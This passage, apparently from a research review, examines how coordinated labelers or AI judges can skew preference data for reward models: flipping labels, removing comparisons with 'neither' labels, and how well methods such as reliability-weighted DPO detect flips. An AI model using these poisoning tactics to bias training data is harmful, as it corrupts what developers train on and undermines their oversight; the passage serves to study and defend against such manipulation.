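Many teams use AI judges instead of human labelers, though Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. A coalition of labelers can't vote on data that an AI judge labels, but the judge may lean the same way on every comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that one AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref comparisons on which people's preferences diverged and 73% of those with high agreement. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal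 18%. Ten thousand labels from such a judge don't average out its leaning, so whoever chooses the judge or writes its instructions has more power over contested comparisons than a small coalition of labelers would.

Developers can also use reward models to correct labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that labels in two public datasets often differed from the rankings of an independent reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a pair of reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to flip. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones, compared with only 69% and 57% when one older reward model was the filter. A truly contested comparison has no correct label to restore, so the label depends on which response the filter scores higher.

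### Finding altered labels

A dissenting label stands out on a consensus comparison but not on a near tie. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove how well any method can tell from a single label whether somebody flipped it. If the true reward gap is d and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

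1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

Even a method that knows the true rewards has an error rate of at least 50% on an exact tie, 10% on a 90–10 comparison and 1% on a 99–1 comparison.

The paper's method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and lowers it if the fitted model strongly contradicts the label. At a weight of zero, training treats the label as reversed. In simulations where only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels, the method flagged 95% of the flips and only 0.8% of the unaltered labels. A rival method, PLC-DPO, flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the unaltered labels.

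Detection was much weaker on a real language model. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 10–30% of the labels in 19,852 comparisons and trained a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters on them. The method found about 30% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the other labels. A separate reward model still preferred the chatbot's answers to those of one trained with ordinary DPO on unaltered labels 53–55% of the time. For chatbots trained with ordinary DPO on the altered labels, that figure was 46% at the lowest flip rate and 35% at the highest.

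Luo and colleagues also simulated flips that depended on a feature unrelated to honest preferences, which is closer than random flipping to what a coalition seeking a particular outcome would do. The method reduced the average angular error of the learned weights only from 0.591 to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for a fit to corrected labels. It starts from an ordinary fit, and if the altered labels have already pulled that fit in the wrong direction, it may treat them as reliable and honest labels as unreliable.

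Asking labelers to check their own records may not help much either. Wu secretly swapped the responses 50 people had chosen for ones they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choices. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

### Experiments on how much consensus data helps

No published experiment seems to vary the share of comparisons on which most people agree and measure how many altered labels the reward model can withstand. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) varies the number of flipped labels and whether the flips are random or depend on length, but not how much people agree on the comparisons.

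The closest result comes from Wu, who flipped 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Flipping the comparisons with the lowest margins made the smaller reward model reverse its order on 40% of held-out comparisons. Flipping those with the highest margins made it reverse its order on 23%, only slightly more than the 20% from random flips. Wu concludes that corrupting ambiguous comparisons does far more damage than corrupting clear ones.

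But the margins seem to be reward gaps, since HH-RLHF doesn't record how many people would choose each response. If honest labelers had split evenly on the low-margin comparisons, swapping all those labels would have produced another even split and done little harm. The damage implies that there was considerable agreement in those labels, which the reward gaps didn't reflect.

Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that reward gaps are a poor guide to disagreement. They tested whether small gaps identify comparisons on which labelers strongly disagree, using a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard reward models, which predict a single reward for each response, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, while models that predict a range of opinions scored up to 0.65. Wu's experiment therefore can't settle whether consensus data protects contested comparisons. To test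 that, researchers would need several labels per comparison. They would keep the contested comparisons and the altered labels fixed, and vary how many features the added consensus data shares with the contested comparisons.

### Getting a comparison removed

Filtering by agreement also lets a coalition keep a comparison from reaching the reward model by making it look disputed. Under the HelpSteer3 rules, a single "Neither response is valid" label is enough. If 10% of labelers belong to a coalition and developers assign labelers at random, the coalition could remove 27% of comparisons with three labelers and 41% of those with five, because at least one member would see them. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this, though their checks for underperforming labelers might catch people who use that label unusually often.

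Ordinary dissent is less effective when there are more labelers. With three labelers, one label for the other response always excludes the comparison, because the labels are either too far apart or round to a tie. With five, one or two dissenting labels drop out as outliers if the other three agree closely. Extra labels therefore protect consensus comparisons from both removal and reversal, but not from the "neither" option.

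Removing comparisons does little to overturn a consensus. If a coalition removes 27% of the comparisons on a subject where 90% of labelers agree, the rest still favor the same response by about the same proportion. Removal may matter more on a contested subject. With fewer labels from which to learn what divides people, the model ranks responses more by features the subject shares with others.

### Sincere minorities

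None of these rules distinguishes a coalition from a minority with a sincere preference, so a rule that suppresses a coalition on a consensus comparison suppresses an honest minority of the same size just as much. If 20% of people honestly prefer the less popular response, their choice makes up 20% of the training data when every label counts separately, 10.4% after a majority vote among three, and 1.5% when only unanimous comparisons remain.

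Such minorities seem to be common, since Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to personal taste. *HelpSteer2* also acknowledges that labelers may differ because a task is subjective rather than because they misunderstood it. The losses may also fall unevenly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups, and argues that a system stops being pluralistic if it reduces several acceptable answers to one target.

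Some newer methods keep the disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of people who chose each response, instead of the majority's choice, using datasets with several labels per comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a distribution of scores for each response, which can have separate peaks for groups that disagree. Training on shares gives a 20% minority 20% of the weight. A 10% coalition has the same influence as if every label counted separately, raising its preferred response's share from 50% to 55% on an evenly split comparison and from 10% to 19% against a 90–10 consensus.
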